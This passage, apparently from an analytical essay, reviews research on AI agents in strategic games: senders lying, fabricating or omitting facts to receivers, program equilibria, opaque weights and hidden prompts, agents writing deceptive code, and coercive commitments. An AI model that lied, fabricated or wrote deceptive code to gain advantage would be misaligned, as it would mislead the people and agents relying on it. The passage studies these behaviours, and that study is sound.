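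Lying about checkable facts brought little benefit. GPT-5-mini told few such lies and did almost as well as the best sender. GPT-4.1-mini never lied, though it omitted a lot, and it outscored Gemini, which lied often. GPT-4.1-mini could not build a reputation for honesty because each round was independent. Its honesty also doesn't prove that it was reluctant to lie, since it may not have recognized what it could gain by lying. In the larger game, Kimi's fabrications worked less well because receivers caught more of them.

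A receiver's score is its accuracy minus what it spent on checks. All five models were about equally accurate, so their scores differed almost entirely because of spending. GPT-4.1-mini was the worst receiver because it paid for far too many checks, not because it was gullible. Mahmud and colleagues gave Grok a spending limit and a summary of how often the best receivers had checked each kind of claim. Its spending on checks in the larger game then fell by about 19%, and its estimates were no less accurate.

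Mahmud and colleagues conclude that models that are better senders are mostly worse receivers. This pattern is weak, with only five models tested. Kimi and Gemini fit it, but GPT-5-mini was good at both roles and GPT-4.1-mini was poor at both.

The clearest evidence that checking matters comes from two variations with Grok as the sender and GPT-5-mini as the receiver. In the first, claims were free and the receiver could check nothing, and Grok lied much more about both kinds of fact. In the second, the receiver automatically saw the truth of anything Grok disclosed, and Grok mostly stopped lying and left out unfavourable facts instead. The receiver's estimates were most accurate in the second variation and least accurate in the first. Because the first variation removed both the cost of making claims and the checks, we can't tell how much each contributed. The prompts also told senders to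 maximise their payoff and to be persuasive, so the game doesn't measure how honest the models would be by default.

### Promises written in code

A computer program can commit to an action in a way a person cannot, because the other side can read the program before it acts. In *Program Equilibrium*, Tennenholtz (2004) has players submit programs that can read each other's text and choose the players' actions. In the earlier prisoner's dilemma, the two partners get 7 each if both work hard and 6 each if neither does. If each submits a program that works hard when the other program's text is identical to its own and slacks otherwise, both work hard. If one partner submits a different program, the other's program slacks, and the partner who deviated gets at most 6 instead of 7.

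This gives an exact meaning to "I will cooperate if you will cooperate". Tennenholtz also proved that programs of this type can sustain any achievable outcome that gives each player at least what it would get if all the others tried to punish it.

Comparing texts is fragile, because one extra space would end the cooperation. Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer, in *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria*, call Tennenholtz's equilibria "very brittle". They instead study programs that run their opponent's program, so that two programs that behave alike are treated the same. Duclaux and colleagues analyse a program that cooperates only if it can find a proof, up to some maximum length, that its opponent will cooperate with it. When two copies meet, each cooperates only if it can prove that the other will. Löb's theorem, a result in logic, implies that both will find a proof and cooperate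 if the maximum length is large enough.

Suppose a program that the challenger could read controlled the island's defences and always fought an invader. If the defender could not switch it off, the challenger would stay away whether or not the defender was resolute. This is an extreme case of tied hands, and it requires control of the weapons. A message-only agent's code can bind only what the agent says. For example, the code could commit the agent to reveal its private information if the other side's program did the same. *Commitment Games with Conditional Information Disclosure* extends program equilibrium to such cases. But the program would still need the defender's resolve as an input, and an irresolute defender could type in "resolute".

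### Why weights are not like source code

Others could also read a language model's weights, the billions of numbers that determine its output, but the weights don't provide the same assurance. Nobody can currently work out from the weights alone what a model will say in a crisis. Two agents with identical weights can behave very differently if their instructions differ, so checking that the weights match is not enough. The challenger would also need to know that the published weights were the ones producing the messages.

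The hidden instructions matter most. Suppose each player can change its program to take any action it likes without changing what the other side observes. Duclaux and colleagues prove that, if players do not randomise over programs, the possible outcomes are then exactly those of the original game. Reading programs therefore achieves nothing, and in a prisoner's dilemma everyone defects. A defender that publishes its agent's weights but keeps the prompt secret is close to this case, because it can change the agent's behaviour without changing anything the challenger sees.

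Partial transparency can still help if it reveals something about behaviour. Duclaux and colleagues simulated a prisoner's dilemma with eight simple programs and varied how much information each received about the program it was facing. When programs had to be at least 80% sure that they were facing one they would cooperate with, full cooperation was impossible with 47% of the available information, but every simulated population reached it with 48%. When they had to be only 50% sure, the threshold was 14% or 7%, depending on the type of information. When they had to be certain, full cooperation required complete transparency. These thresholds depend on the eight programs, and Duclaux and colleagues acknowledge a large gap between such programs and language models.

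Language models could narrow this gap by writing ordinary code that acts for them. In *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*, Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner (2025) asked models whether each of 239 programs would cooperate for ten rounds with a partner that always cooperated. The best model, o4-mini, was right 88% of the time after the researchers removed comments and informative names. Newer models would probably do better, but whether 88% is enough depends on the stakes. If trusting a bad program loses ten times what trusting a good one gains, the reader must be at least 91% sure that the program is good. Agents can also write code that deceives its reader. When Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner told agents to use deception where it helped, some of their programs included feints, though these agents did not do much better than their opponents.

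*Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving* (2025) proposes using language models as approximate interpreters of each other's code. This avoids some of the practical difficulties of formal proofs but gives up the certainty that made Tennenholtz's promises credible.

### Whether agents could be more credible than states

Some researchers expect AI agents to make commitments more credibly than people or states can. *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024) suggests that assistants could make verifiable commitments through program equilibria, in which each agent's program can read the others' code and act on what it finds. It also suggests that assistants could explore many more possible binding agreements than people could negotiate face to face. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025) adds that agents could carry out commitments with complicated conditions. A government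 cannot commit itself through program equilibria because it cannot publish a readable, binding description of how its cabinet will decide.

The argument is strongest when both sides know everything relevant and lack only a way to bind themselves. *Open Problems in Cooperative AI* (2020) makes this point about the prisoner's dilemma, where a conditional commitment would help but more communication would not. An agent can make such a commitment only if it controls the action it promises. An agent that controlled weapons could also use its credibility to coerce others. *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* compares this to a driver in a game of chicken who throws the steering wheel out of the car, and *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* warns of extortion and brinkmanship.

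Shared training might offer a message-only agent another source of credibility. If both sides use the same model, the challenger's agent could consider what it would say in the defender's place. *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?* (2026) tested a related idea by telling models how similar their decisions were to another agent's. This information could lead models to cooperate, but its effect differed drastically between models. The data used to measure similarity made little or no difference to how much they cooperated. When models judged similarity themselves from another model's reasoning, they consistently rated that reasoning as highly similar to their own.

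Even an accurate judgement of similarity would reveal little about resolve, because resolute and irresolute defenders can use the same model. Shared training helps only if that model rarely bluffs. If it would bluff for an irresolute defender only one time in five, a claim of resolve would keep the challenger away, as in the earlier example with the same odds. But irresolute defenders would have a reason to switch to a model that bluffs more readily, or to lie to the one they had. If half of them did so and always claimed resolve as a result, irresolute defenders would make that claim 60% of the time overall. After hearing it, the challenger would put the probability that the defender is resolute at only 0.42, and would go ahead with the challenge.
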